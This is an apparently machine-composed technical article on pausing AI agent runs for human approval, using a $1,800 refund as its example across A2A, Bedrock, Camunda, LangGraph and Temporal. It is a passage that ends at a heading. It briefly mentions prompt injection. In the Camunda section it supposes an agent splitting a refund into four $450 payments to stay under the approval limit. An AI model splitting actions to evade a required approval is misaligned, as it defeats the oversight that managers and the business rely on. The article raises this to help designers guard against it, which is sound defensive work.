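# Human approval, input and handoff steps in AI agent workflows

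## How an agent's work is paused for a person

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and calls other software to carry it out. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process paperwork, and a single task may last minutes or days. Organisations do not want agents to take some steps alone, such as paying out money or deleting records. In these cases, the software usually pauses until a person gives permission or supplies something that is missing, then continues from where it stopped. Engineers often call this "human in the loop".

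### Agents, tool calls and workflows

Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, defines an agent as a system in which a language model directs the process and picks its tools as it goes. It contrasts this with a workflow, in which a developer's code fixes the order of the steps in advance and a model carries out some of them. Many real systems mix the two, with an agent working inside one step of a fixed process.

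A language model by itself only produces output such as text. To act, it produces a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and the values to pass to it, for instance "issue refund", an order number and an amount. The program around the model reads the request, runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which then chooses the next step. Most approval mechanisms work after the model has made the request but before the function runs. The program holds the call and puts a question to a person.

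A run is one execution of a workflow or agent task, from start to end. A workflow engine is software that runs a multi-step process, tracks its progress and determines which step comes next. One example is Step Functions, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers can run several agents inside one Step Functions process, in parallel or in sequence, and place human approval steps around them.

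A multi-agent workflow often has an orchestrator, which is an agent or ordinary program that assigns work to the agents and collects their results. Pauses are harder to arrange in these workflows because the agent that needs an answer may have no direct contact with the person who can give it.

### A refund of $1,800

Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer support. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and proposes a refund of $1,800. Company rules require a manager's approval for any refund above $500, but the manager is not part of the conversation and may not be at work. Anthropic lists refunds among the things that support agents can handle through software.

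A small set of states is enough to follow this task:

```
submitted --> working --> completed, failed, cancelled or rejected
               |   ^
               v   |
              waiting --> failed, cancelled or rejected
```

The names come largely from Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents exchange tasks. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, divides the states other than the active ones into terminal and "interrupted" states. The terminal states are completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. The interrupted states, in which the task waits, are input-required, when the agent needs something from the user, and auth-required, when it needs authentication.

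The refund task's status is "submitted" when the customer's message arrives and "working" once the agent starts on it. When the agent proposes the $1,800 refund, the program compares the amount with the $500 limit, holds the tool call and changes the status to "waiting". If the manager approves, the status returns to "working", the payment goes out, the agent writes to the customer and the status becomes "completed". If the payment service returns an error that the agent cannot resolve, the status becomes "failed". If the customer withdraws the complaint before the manager answers, the status becomes "cancelled".

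In A2A, the "rejected" state means that the agent declined the task, perhaps because the customer asked about another shop's order. It does not mean that a manager turned down the refund, as the name might suggest. After a manager does so, the agent can resume work, explain the decision to the customer and finish the task as "completed", so the final state does not show whether the refund was paid.

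Under the rules in the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a task in a terminal state cannot restart, so a customer who comes back a week later starts a new task, which can refer to the old one. A task waiting for a manager's answer continues as the same task when the answer comes, however late.

### Four kinds of pause

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. This definition covers several situations in which the person does quite different things.

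| Pause | What starts it | What the person can answer | In the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of an action | A rule that developers attached to the action | Approve, edit or reject | The manager decides on the $1,800 |
| Missing information | The agent, or a tool it has called | Supply the information or decline | The customer gives the order number |
| Authority or credentials | A system that requires a login or permission | Sign in, grant access or refuse | An employee signs in to the payment service |
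| Handoff | The agent, a rule, the customer or an employee | Take over the work, and perhaps return it later | A support employee takes over the conversation |

Ordinary code can trigger an approval step, so the step need not depend on the model's judgment. For the refund agent, code can compare $1,800 with $500, so the model doesn't have to recognise that the sum is large. A report on managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of answers from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. The person can approve, edit or reject each tool call. By editing the call, the manager can allow $1,200 instead of $1,800 without making the agent start again.

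A request for information usually starts with the model, and a yes or no can't answer it. In an example from AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*, a user asks what to do today, and the agent asks where the user is so that it can look up the weather.

Credentials raise a different problem because they can give an agent access to more than the current action requires. When an agent needs a login for another system in the middle of a task, the A2A Project recommends that it move the task to auth-required and describe what it needs. In Corti's *Task lifecycle*, which documents one implementation of the protocol, a task can also go directly from submitted to auth-required, before any work has begun. An employee who signs in to the payment service gives the agent access to it but does not approve any particular refund, so a system that treats the login as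 an approval skips the manager's approval.

A handoff transfers responsibility for the work to a person. In customer support, for example, an employee takes over writing to the customer and deciding what to do, and the agent may never resume. After the other kinds of pause, the agent continues with the answer it received.

The four kinds do not correspond one-to-one with protocol states. A2A has no separate state for an approval or a handoff, so a request for the manager's decision and a request for an order number can both appear as input-required. Software that reads only the state cannot determine whom to contact. The expected wait also differs by kind. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the cloud company Cloudflare, gives the typical wait as minutes when a tool asks the user for something, and months or years for an approval inside a business process.

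### User confirmation and return of control

Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, offers two levels of human control over a tool call. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* (2025) demonstrates both with an assistant that employees use to book time off.

The simpler level is user confirmation. The developer marks the actions that need it. For example, an assistant can look up an employee's remaining leave without asking but must ask before it books any. When the model chooses a marked action, the application receives the function's name, the proposed values and an identifier for the call. It shows these to the user and sends back the answer, CONFIRM or DENY. The agent runs the function with the values shown only if the user confirms. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* says the purpose is to protect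 against prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that someone has planted in data the agent reads.

At the other level, return of control, the agent prepares the call but passes it to the application instead of running it. The application can show the values in a form and let the user change them. It can then run the function and return the result under the same identifier, after which the model continues. In the time-off example, an employee notices that the request starts on a Sunday and corrects the date. Developers set return of control for a whole group of actions, but they can switch on user confirmation for individual actions.

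Editing can introduce errors that the agent doesn't catch, because the agent checks the values before the person changes them. AWS gives the example of an employee with five days of leave who asks for three. The agent checks the balance and returns control, and the employee then changes the three to 100. Only the application's own check can stop that request. A manager who types 18,000 in place of 1,800 creates the same problem, because the agent compared the amount with the order total before the edit.

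Neither level fits the refund as it stands. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends both levels for cases where the end user is also the approver. A support agent's end user is the customer, who has a clear incentive to approve the refund. The shop's application would have to find a manager, deliver the request and handle a missing reply, because AWS leaves timeouts and escalation to the application at both levels. For a separate reviewer, AWS suggests a Step Functions process that issues a token, pauses, and continues when an approval application returns the token with a decision.

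AWS has since renamed the service Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Existing agents still run. The replacement, AgentCore, keeps return of control under another name. The agent calls an "inline function tool" and pauses while the client's code handles the call.

### Why a program cannot simply wait

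The easiest way to program a pause is with a line of code that shows a question and waits for an answer before the program continues. This works when the person who must answer is at the keyboard, but not when they are away for days.

During the wait, the conversation, the order details, the proposed amount and the place in the code where execution stopped exist only in the memory of one process. If the shop installs a new version of its software on Saturday, or the machine restarts, all of it disappears, and the manager's approval on Monday has no run to resume. The process also occupies memory while doing nothing, and a hundred pending refunds may tie up a hundred processes. The hosting platform may also end the session before the manager replies. On AgentCore's runtime, a blocking wait can prevent the program from answering the platform's health checks, and AWS warns that the session ends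 if they go unanswered for 15 minutes.

Systems built for long waits save the state of the run to durable storage and let the process stop. When the person answers, the system starts a new process. Cloudflare's workflow product can hold an approval open for months without keeping an agent running.

The new process then has to get back to where the old one stopped. It can load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, or replay the run by executing the code again against a record of what already happened. Cloudflare's runtime for model-written code uses replay. After an approval, it runs the same code from the beginning, takes the results of completed calls from a log, and executes the approved call when it reaches it.

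An agent can safely repeat some steps but not others. A side effect is a change outside the workflow, such as a payment, an email or a deleted file. Looking up the order has no side effect, so it is safe to repeat. An operation is also safe to repeat if it is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an order as refunded is idempotent, but sending the customer $1,800 is not, because after a repeat the shop has paid $3,600. The shop can make the payment idempotent by attaching a unique reference to it, provided that the payment service ignores a second request with the same reference.

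If the process crashes after paying the refund but before recording the payment, the log won't show that the refund was paid. The resumed run may then pay it again, even though the manager approved only one refund.

### Five questions about any pause

Any system that pauses a run raises questions about what it saves and what it repeats when the run resumes. It also raises questions about the people involved: who may answer, what happens if nobody does, and what evidence remains.

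Developers can easily forget to restrict who may answer. In Cloudflare's sample application for expense approvals, the function that approves a request takes the approver's name as an input, and the sample web page always passes the word "admin". The code is only an illustration, but a company that copied it unchanged would have no check that a manager, rather than a support employee, had clicked the button.

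When the person doesn't respond, workflows usually rely on reminders, deadlines and escalation, which means passing the request to another person or a higher authority. In one example, Cloudflare sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24, and in another it sets a limit of seven days. When time runs out, AWS suggests going to a second reviewer or management, or using a safe default, which is typically to block the action. Blocking protects the shop's $1,800 but leaves a customer with a broken coffee machine and no reply, so the agent still needs an instruction for what to tell them.

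An approval record stores who decided what, when, about which action and on what information. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. Cloudflare's sample table has fields only for a workflow identifier, the decision, the name of the person who decided, the time and an optional reason. It doesn't record the amount or what the reviewer saw, so anyone who later wanted to know whether the manager had approved $1,800 or $1,200 would have to work it out from other data.

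AWS advises developers to store the full context of a request before they notify the reviewer, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. It also advises them to show this context where the reviewer approves or denies the request. Developers still can't tell from the stored record how carefully the reviewer read it, and reviewers can pay less attention as requests accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue.

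## Human tasks in business process engines

Banks and insurers ran paperwork through workflow engines decades before they had language models. Employees did many of the steps, so the engine had to find the right person, wait for an answer and act if none came. Some vendors now let customers add AI agents to these processes, and the agents' approval requests reach employees the same way as their other work.

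### The worklist

In 1995 the Workflow Management Coalition, a group of companies that wanted their workflow products to work together, issued a common model of such products, Hollingsworth's *The Workflow Reference Model*. In this model, when a process reaches a step for a person, the engine puts an item on a worklist, which is a queue of work for one user or a group. A separate program, the worklist handler, shows people the items and reports finished ones to the engine.

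A designer can assign a step to a role, such as claims manager, instead of a named person. When a run reaches that step, the engine looks up who holds the role, so staff can change jobs without anyone redrawing the process. Supervisors can change how the engine shares out work, follow alerts about missed deadlines and trace the history of a run.

Amazon's confirmation feature left the shop's developers to find a manager and deliver the $1,800 request. A worklist does both.

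### The life of a human task

WS-HumanTask, a later specification from the industry standards body OASIS (*Web Services*, 2010), defines the states of a human task and who may move it from one state to the next.

| State | Meaning | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The task exists but nobody can take it yet | The engine looks up the managers |
| Ready | Several people may take it | It is on every manager's list |
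| Reserved | One person has it | A manager has claimed it |
| In progress | That person has started | The manager is reading the request |
| Completed | The person has given an answer | The manager approves or rejects |
| Failed | The person could not do the work | The order record is unreadable |
| Suspended | Work has stopped for now and can resume | The manager waits for a photograph |
| Obsolete | Someone skipped an optional task | Not available, because approval is compulsory |
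| Exited or error | The process withdrew the task, or a fault ended it | The customer drops the complaint |

As with the final states in Agent2Agent, "completed" does not show whether the manager said yes. The answer is in the task's output.

Claiming the task keeps two managers from deciding the same refund. The manager who claimed it can release it to the whole group or delegate it to one colleague. Delegation can weaken the rule about who approves, because the colleague becomes an eligible owner even if the designer never listed them. OASIS provides a setting for who may receive a delegated task, and its example of a simple to-do item sets it to "anybody". The shop would have to restrict the setting to managers.

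If the engine finds no managers, perhaps because the staff directory is down, it must still create the task. The task then waits until a business administrator responsible for that type of task nominates someone.

A task can have one deadline for starting and another for finishing, both measured from its creation. Claiming a task reserves it but doesn't start it, so the start deadline still applies. If a manager claims the refund and goes home without starting it, the escalation still happens when that deadline passes.

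In the specification's insurance example, escalation begins when nobody has started on a claim for three days. If the claim is for less than 10,000, the engine reminds the people who could take it and, if the claim has high priority, also notifies the regional manager. The engine reassigns larger claims to a named employee. None of these actions approves or rejects the claim.

For every event, the engine records the time, the person who caused it, the owner before and after, and the resulting state. Unlike Cloudflare's sample approval table, it also keeps the task's input, so an auditor can see that the request was for $1,800.

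According to OASIS, the committee responsible for the specification had no plans in 2012 to make it a full standard. At least one current engine, Kogito, still offers the specification's states. They are not the default set, but IBM Community (2025) explains how to switch them on.

### The refund as a diagram

Many engines run diagrams in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard set of symbols for processes. A step for a person is a user task. In the engine from the software company Camunda, the run stops at a user task until someone completes it, as Camunda's *User tasks* explains. The refund could look like this:

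```
agent proposes $1,800
        |
        v
[user task: a manager decides] --24-hour timer--> [notify regional manager]
        |
        v
    approved?
     |     |
    yes    no
     |     |
     v     |
   [pay]   |
     |     |
     v     v
[write to the customer]
```

*BPMN Timer Events*, part of the documentation for another process system, PROCEED, explains that a designer can attach a timer to the edge of a user task, either to interrupt the task or to start other work in parallel. The timer in the diagram starts parallel work, so the regional manager gets a notice after 24 hours and the original manager can still answer. With an interrupting timer, the engine would withdraw the task and could create a new one for the regional manager. If a parallel timer started a second approval task with its own payment step, both managers might approve and the shop would pay twice.

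A due date alone does not provide this. In the Camunda forum thread *How to Set Task Level Due Date in Days Out from Modeler?*, Jenna asked whether anything happens when a task's due date arrives. The reply referred her to the documentation for the date field and to timers for modelling events during a task.

The shop also bars anyone who proposes a refund from approving it, a rule auditors call separation of duties. WS-HumanTask gives such people the role of "excluded owners", and the engine removes them from the list of people who may claim the task. If the only manager on duty proposed the refund, the list is empty and an administrator has to nominate someone else.

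Designers using Camunda can write an expression that determines the eligible reviewers. One example in the documentation is meant to remove a book's author from the list of its reviewers. However, current releases of Tasklist, the application in which employees see their tasks, use access permissions, not these lists, to decide who can see or take a task. A shop that relied on the expression alone would have the rule in its diagram, but whoever proposed the refund could still approve it if their permissions allowed it.

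Applying the rule to an agent has no effect, because the agent is not one of the managers. The shop instead needs to exclude the person who set the agent to work, such as a manager who asks it to refund a friend's order.

### An agent inside the process

Camunda added built-in agents to its diagrams in April 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The designer draws an ad-hoc sub-process, a box of steps with no fixed order, and these steps become the agent's tools.

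Camunda's *AI agents* describes how the model, the engine and the designer divide the work. When the model makes a tool call, the engine runs the matching step in the box. The model may use a tool several times, use several at once or ignore some. The designer chooses the tools in the box and sets what happens before and after it. The engine also handles retries, stored data and tasks for people.

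A user task can be one of the agent's tools. In a tutorial from Camunda (2025), an agent that sends messages has a Slack tool, an email tool and a user task named "Ask an Expert". If the agent needs an email address or guidance on tone, it can send a question to a person, who answers on a form. The model chooses whether to use this task, so if the shop placed "ask a manager" and "pay refund" side by side in the box, the model could call "pay refund" without first calling "ask a manager".

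The designer can remove that choice by making the tool a chain of steps, because the engine offers the model only the first step, the one with no arrow leading into it. Camunda's *Add tools to an AI agent* shows a chain that begins with a user task in which a person approves or rejects an email. The engine then either sends the email or records the refusal, and returns the outcome to the model. In the refund process, the model could call the request to the manager but could not directly call the payment that follows it.

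If a tool returns no result, the engine sends the model a standard message that the tool ran successfully. If the designer forgets to return the manager's refusal, the agent may therefore tell the customer that the $1,800 is on its way. Camunda's *AI agent tool definitions* describes a different hazard for steps that wait for an outside message. If two runs wait for a message with the same name and key, the engine may deliver the reply to either one without warning. A manager's approval of a $600 refund could then release the $1,800 one, unless each request has its own key.

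Designers can also place the person after the agent. In an export process from Camunda, the agent reads shipping notes, calls several tools and returns a decision, and a fixed branch then sends flagged shipments to an employee. Because the branch acts on the agent's decision, no employee sees a shipment that the agent wrongly clears. A branch that compares the refund amount with $500 is safer because it does not rely on the agent's judgment.

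Camunda offers two versions of its AI agent. The one it recommends for most cases, described in *AI Agent Sub-process connector*, runs the loop between model and tools automatically. To have a person check tool calls in general, designers need the other version, in which they draw the loop themselves and can add steps such as approval, which Camunda suggests.

The diagram doesn't show all of an agent's work. A single box can connect the agent to an outside server whose tools the engine discovers only when the agent starts. If the agent runs on other software, Camunda can display only what that software reports.

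### How often people build in an approval

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public n8n workflow templates that use language models. n8n is a tool for connecting online services with little or no programming. The study followed the connections for up to six steps from each model to find out whether its output could reach an external action, such as sending an email, and what came in between.

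| Between the model and an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| Only automatic steps, such as a condition or format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| No intermediate control | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Among the 4,268 workflows in which the model's output could reach an external action, about 3.9% had an approval step. This figure may overstate human approval, because a workflow counted if it had one approved path, even if it contained other actions that nobody approved. It may also be too low, because the researchers did not accept loose words such as "review" or "confirm" as evidence of human control, and their method could miss a person who later sends an email that the workflow saved as a draft.

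Many of the actions, such as sending a message to the user's own Slack channel, may need no approval. Public templates are often tutorials or demonstrations, and they can't show how often companies use approval steps in their private workflows.

Two templates that Tang and colleagues describe in detail show how much the designs vary. One sends a model's draft to a reviewer by Slack or email. Approval and rejection lead to separate paths, and if the reviewer doesn't reply, the workflow escalates to a manager. In the other, a model extracts amounts from scanned invoices. Code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database, and an employee decides only the ambiguous cases. These checks do not fully compare the extracted data with the original invoice, so a misread amount could go unnoticed if the rest of the record looks correct.

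### Fixed diagrams and unforeseen paths

Before any money moves, a compliance officer can see in the diagram where the manager is involved, and software can check that every path to the payment includes an approval. Camunda's *Design and architecture* recommends a fixed order where regulation dictates the sequence of steps. UiPath's *Best practices for building agents* likewise advises against putting long processes with hard business rules inside an agent. Oracle's *Add and Configure User Tasks* gives approving an agent's transaction above a certain amount as a typical user task, which matches the refund case.

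The objection is that customers bring problems the diagram's designer did not anticipate. The person with the broken coffee machine may also have moved house and paid partly with a voucher. A diagram of every combination would be unreadable, but the agent would get stuck on any combination left out. Engine makers had partial solutions before AI agents arrived. Flowable, another engine maker, points to case management models, in which a user task can become available when certain conditions hold. Camunda's box of tools similarly lets the AI model choose the order of steps.

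That freedom lets the model defeat the diagram's purpose without breaking any of its rules. Because the model can use a tool repeatedly, it could issue four $450 refunds for the same coffee machine. Each is below the $500 limit, so the shop would pay $1,800 without a manager seeing any of the refunds. To prevent this, the check has to apply the limit to the total refunded for the order.

Broad tools also make the diagram less informative. In one example in Camunda's instructions, the model supplies the web address that a tool calls, so the diagram shows that the agent contacts something but not what. If that tool could reach the payment service, someone inspecting the drawn paths would miss the payment.

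For the refund, it makes sense to let the agent look up orders and question the customer in any sequence, but to allow payment only through a fixed series of steps with narrow inputs. Camunda also advises designers to give agents fixed ways to hand work to a person, and not to rely only on the model's stated confidence. There is little evidence yet on how well such designs work in daily use. In *Key Principles in Designing Agents for Production*, Deehan (2026) counts more than 30 working prototypes from Camunda's work with over 130 customers, which indicates interest more than reliability.

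## LangGraph: saving an agent's state and restarting the step

Many developers write agents in ordinary code, with no process engine to create a task for a manager. LangGraph, an open-source library for building agents, has a function that pauses a run partway through that code until an answer arrives. LangGraph then restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, rather than from the line where it paused, so a payment made in that step before the pause can go out twice.

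### Nodes, state and checkpoints

According to LangChain's *Graph API*, an agent in LangGraph has three parts. Nodes are the steps, each a function that may call a language model, look up an order or make a payment. Edges determine which node runs next, sometimes depending on a condition. The state is the data that the nodes share, such as the conversation, the order number and the proposed amount. A node reads the state and returns changes to it.

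LangGraph saves a checkpoint each time a node, or a group of nodes running in parallel, has finished. A graph with two nodes in sequence produces four checkpoints, according to LangChain's *Checkpointers*: an empty one, one with the input, and one after each node. Each checkpoint also records which node is due to run next, but not the local variables of a function that is still running.

Checkpoints belong to a thread, and the calling program chooses the thread's identifier. The shop could use one thread for each complaint. To continue a paused run, the program must pass the same identifier and the right kind of input. The customer might write "Any news?" while the refund is pending. If the program passes this message as new input, LangGraph starts from the first node instead of resuming the paused one, and the agent might propose the refund a second time.

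### A pause from question to answer

A node can ask for the manager's approval in one line:

```python
approved = interrupt("Refund $1,800 for the coffee machine?")
```

LangChain's *Interrupts* describes what happens next:

1. The call to `interrupt()` raises an exception, which stops the node.
2. LangGraph saves the state and the pending question.
3. Control returns to the program that started the run, together with the question. The process can now shut down.
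4. The program shows the question to the manager, perhaps on a web page.
5. When the manager answers, the program calls the graph with the same thread identifier and `Command(resume=True)`, or `False` for a refusal.
6. LangGraph loads the saved state and runs the node from its first line. This time `interrupt()` returns the manager's answer and the node continues.

An older LangChain guide compares `interrupt()` to Python's `input()`, which also shows a question and returns the answer. After `input()`, the program continues from the same line because its process has been waiting there. LangGraph may have to resume in a new process, and the checkpoint holds the state from before the node began, so LangGraph runs the node again from the start.

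The pause relies on an exception, so error-handling code can cancel it by accident. If a developer wraps the call in a block that catches every exception, the run doesn't pause, and the node continues without an answer from the manager.

### How one approval leads to two payments

Suppose the developer writes the refund as a single node that asks the manager for approval, makes the payment and then asks what to tell the customer.

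```python
def refund(state):
    approved = interrupt("Refund $1,800?")
    if not approved:
        return {"status": "refused"}
    pay(state["order_id"], 1800)
    message = interrupt("What should we tell the customer?")
    return {"status": "paid", "message": message}
```

The payment stands after the first pause but before the second. LangGraph runs this function three times:

| Execution | First question | Payment | Second question | Total paid |
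|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the node | Pauses | Not reached | Not reached | $0 |
| After the approval | Returns the approval | $1,800 | Pauses | $1,800 |
| After the message | Returns the stored approval | $1,800 | Returns the message | $3,600 |

The shop pays the refund twice on a single approval, unless the payment service refuses a second refund on the same order. The manager gets no warning, because LangGraph reuses the stored approval instead of asking again. A test that ends after the first payment would miss the mistake.

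Any other code before a pause also runs again. If the node logs "approval requested" before it pauses, it logs a duplicate entry when the run resumes, and an auditor could count two requests instead of one.

A repeated model call can change the amount after the manager has approved it. Suppose the node asks the model for an amount, gets $1,800 and pauses for approval. When the workflow resumes, the node calls the model again and might get $2,100, which the code would then pay even though the manager approved $1,800. To prevent this, the developer can call the model in an earlier node, so that the amount is already in the saved state.

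### Preventing the second payment

The simplest fix is to move the payment below the last pause, so that it runs only after the manager has answered both questions. However, the customer then has to wait for the money until the manager has written a message.

Splitting the node avoids that delay:

```python
def ask_manager(state):
    return {"approved": interrupt("Refund $1,800?")}

def pay_refund(state):
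    pay(state["order_id"], 1800)
    return {"status": "paid"}

def ask_for_message(state):
    return {"message": interrupt("What should we tell the customer?")}
```

A conditional edge leads from the first node to the payment only if the manager approved. LangGraph saves a checkpoint after the payment, so answering the second question restarts only the last node. Developers can also keep a single node and wrap each operation in a LangGraph task. LangGraph stores the result of a completed task and doesn't run the task again when the workflow resumes.

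Neither arrangement fully protects against a crash between the payment and the checkpoint that records it. According to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, LangGraph guarantees that a node runs at least once, but not that a payment inside it happens exactly once.

The remedy is again to give the payment a unique reference, which developers call an idempotency key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company stores the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result if the same request arrives again. If the key is the same but the amount differs, Stripe returns an error.

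The program has to send the same key on every attempt. If the payment node generates a random key and the process dies before the node returns, the key is lost. The next attempt generates a new one, and Stripe treats the request as a new payment. Building the key from a value already in the state, such as the refund request number, is safer. The order number would be a poor choice for a shop that sometimes makes two legitimate refunds on one order.

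If no suitable number exists, a separate node can generate the key before the payment node runs. The checkpoint must reach storage before the payment starts, and LangChain recommends the "sync" setting for this. LangChain says that in Python, this setting makes LangGraph write each checkpoint before it starts the next step. In JavaScript, the next step can start before the write finishes, so a crash could still lose the key.

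Keys also expire. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that reusing a deleted key can trigger a new payment. Version 2 has a 30-day window. In the original single node, if the manager approved the refund on Friday and wrote the message on Monday, the second payment could go through even with the correct key. A developer who adds a key should therefore still move the payment or split the node.

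When the payment service's reply never arrives, the shop doesn't know whether the customer has the money. LangChain and Stripe both advise checking with the payment service. Stripe tells version 1 users that, after 24 hours, they should not retry with either the old key or a new one until they know what happened.

### Matching answers to questions

Two branches of a graph can pause at the same time. A manager might be deciding on the refund while a warehouse employee confirms that the broken machine has arrived. Each question has its own identifier. To answer both in one call, the program sends a list that pairs each identifier with its answer.

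Within a single node, LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose a node loops through a list of refunds and asks a manager about each one. The manager approves the first, for the coffee machine, but another refund is added to the top of the list before the run resumes. LangGraph applies the manager's approval to the new refund. LangChain therefore advises developers to keep the questions in the same order and not to skip any conditionally.

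A similar problem affects code that repeats a question until the answer is valid. LangChain's older guide recommended a loop inside the node, but the current documentation warns against this because each new answer makes LangGraph repeat all the earlier rounds. It recommends a node that presents the question once per run, stores any error message in the state and uses an edge to return to itself.

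LangGraph accepts any answer that converts to JSON unless the developer specifies its form. If the program sends the text "no" instead of the value `False`, the line `if not approved` doesn't stop the refund, because Python treats any non-empty text as true.

Recent versions of the library let developers attach a response schema, which describes the expected answer, such as a required true-or-false decision and an optional note. If the schema is a Python type, LangGraph checks the answer and reports an error if it doesn't fit, and the program can try again on the same thread. If the schema is plain JSON, LangGraph passes it to the program for building a form but doesn't check the answer. Even when the answer is checked, a schema that requires a number would accept 18,000 in place of 1,800 unless the developer sets a maximum below 18,000.

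LangGraph also has fixed breakpoints, which stop the run before or after a named node. LangChain recommends them for debugging but not for approvals. A breakpoint before the payment node would stop a $20 refund as well as the $1,800 one, but code can instead check the amount and call `interrupt()` only for refunds above $500. The program also resumes from a breakpoint without passing an answer, so a refusal has to be recorded some other way.

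### Storage and changes during the wait

The developer chooses where LangGraph keeps its checkpoints. The in-memory option is for experiments, and its contents disappear when the process stops. SQLite, a small database stored in a file, suits experiments and work on one machine. For production, LangChain recommends a database server such as PostgreSQL. LangChain's sample code for approvals uses the in-memory option, with a comment that production needs something more durable. LangGraph running on Temporal, a system that rebuilds runs from a record of past events, is an exception. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* recommends the in-memory option because Temporal saves the run itself.

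The shop may also change its software during the wait. LangGraph combines the saved state with the current version of the graph, so if the shop deploys new code on Saturday, a refund that paused on Friday resumes on Monday with the new code. Developers can add nodes and change edges without breaking paused runs, but if they rename or remove the node that is due to run next, the run fails. If they rename a field in the state, paused runs lose the value saved under the old name.

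The facts behind the approval can change too. Another employee may already have refunded the customer by telephone. LangChain advises rereading outside information after a long pause, before any step that changes something. The payment node should therefore check the order's refund history again, even though the agent checked it on Friday.

Checkpoints also let a developer run a thread again from an earlier point, for example to investigate a complaint. LangGraph repeats everything after that point, including calls to outside services. If the developer picks the checkpoint between the approval and the payment, the shop pays again without asking the manager again. An idempotency key prevents the second payment only until the key expires.

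### The same pause in two other libraries

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, attaches the pause to the tool. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that developers either mark a tool as always needing approval or supply a function that decides for each call. The refund tool's function could compare the amount with $500. In OpenAI's example, the function requires approval for an email only if its subject contains the word "refund", so an email with the subject "Your money back" would be sent without approval.

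When a tool call needs approval, the run stops and returns the tool's name and the proposed values. The program can save the run's state as text, load it later in another process, record an approval or rejection, and resume. The tool's function hasn't started when the run stops, so the pause doesn't cause a payment inside it to run twice. If an agent uses a second agent as a tool and the second agent's action needs approval, OpenAI notes that the request appears on the outer run, where the program already checks for requests.

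An approval normally covers one call, but the program can record a lasting approval that lets later calls to the tool proceed without asking. This would be a mistake for refunds, because the manager's decision on one $1,800 payment would also allow the next one. For long waits, OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the saved state, so the program can resume an old run with the matching code.

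According to Microsoft, a step in Microsoft Agent Framework sends a request message out of the workflow, and the framework routes the response back to that step. In Python, a separate function receives the response along with the original request. The code that sent the request doesn't run again, so the design resembles LangGraph's split nodes. Tools that need approval use the same mechanism.

The framework saves unanswered requests in its checkpoints and sends them again when it restores a run. A program can't supply the answer during the restore, so it has to wait for the repeated request before responding. If the shop's program emails the manager about every request, the manager gets another email after each restore unless the program keeps track of which requests it has already emailed.

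### What developers have to add

All three libraries return the request to the calling program, which must then find a manager and get an answer. A process engine with a worklist does much of this itself.

In LangGraph, `Command(resume=True)` contains the decision but not the name of the person who made it. Any code that can call the graph with the right thread identifier can approve the refund, so the shop's server has to enforce the rules about who may approve. The server should also take the approver's name from the login when it records the approval.

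LangGraph waits indefinitely for the manager's reply. Its time limits for nodes don't cover the wait, because they apply to a single attempt, which ends when the node pauses. The shop needs its own scheduled job to find old requests, remind the manager and escalate to someone else.

Escalation can send the same request to two managers. If both approve, the second approval may arrive after the payment, when the run has paused to ask what to tell the customer. LangGraph would then use the second approval's value, "True", as the text of the message. A worklist avoids this by letting only one manager claim the request, but in LangGraph the program has to detect the second approval and discard it.

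A shop that already has an approval system can keep the decision there. LangChain recommends submitting the request and saving its number in one node, then pausing in the next. When the run resumes, the second node takes the resume value only as a sign that someone has returned, and looks up the decision in the approval system. If the manager hasn't decided, it pauses again. If the amount changes from $1,200 to $1,800 in the meantime, the agent submits a new request, so the manager's approval of the first amount can't release the second.

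## Temporal: waiting days for an approval without losing the run

A LangGraph run can wait as long as necessary for the manager, but the shop has to build its own reminders and deadlines. In Temporal, an open-source workflow engine, timers survive crashes, so the deadline can be part of the workflow. Developers write the process as ordinary code, and Temporal records each step as it finishes. If the machine running the code fails, another can rebuild the run from the record and continue, which engineers call durable execution.

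### The event history

Temporal's server stores the state of every run and hands out work to the shop's own processes, called workers, which run the code. Developers divide that code into workflows and activities. A workflow is a function that sets the order of the steps, and an activity is a function that deals with the outside world, for example by calling a model, emailing a manager or paying a refund.

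Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as its example. The workflow adds up the price, finds the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. The worker adds up the price itself, and the server records nothing. To find the distance, the worker sends the server a command to schedule an activity. The server records an event when it schedules the activity, another when the activity starts and a third, with the result, when the activity completes. These events make up the run's event history, which the server keeps in a database.

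After a crash, a worker fetches the history and runs the workflow function again from its first line, with the original input. When the code requests an activity that has already completed, the worker takes the result from the history instead of running it again. Once the code passes the last recorded event, the worker sends commands to the server as usual. Within an interrupted step, LangGraph reuses saved results only for operations that the developer has wrapped in a task.

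### Why a model call belongs in an activity

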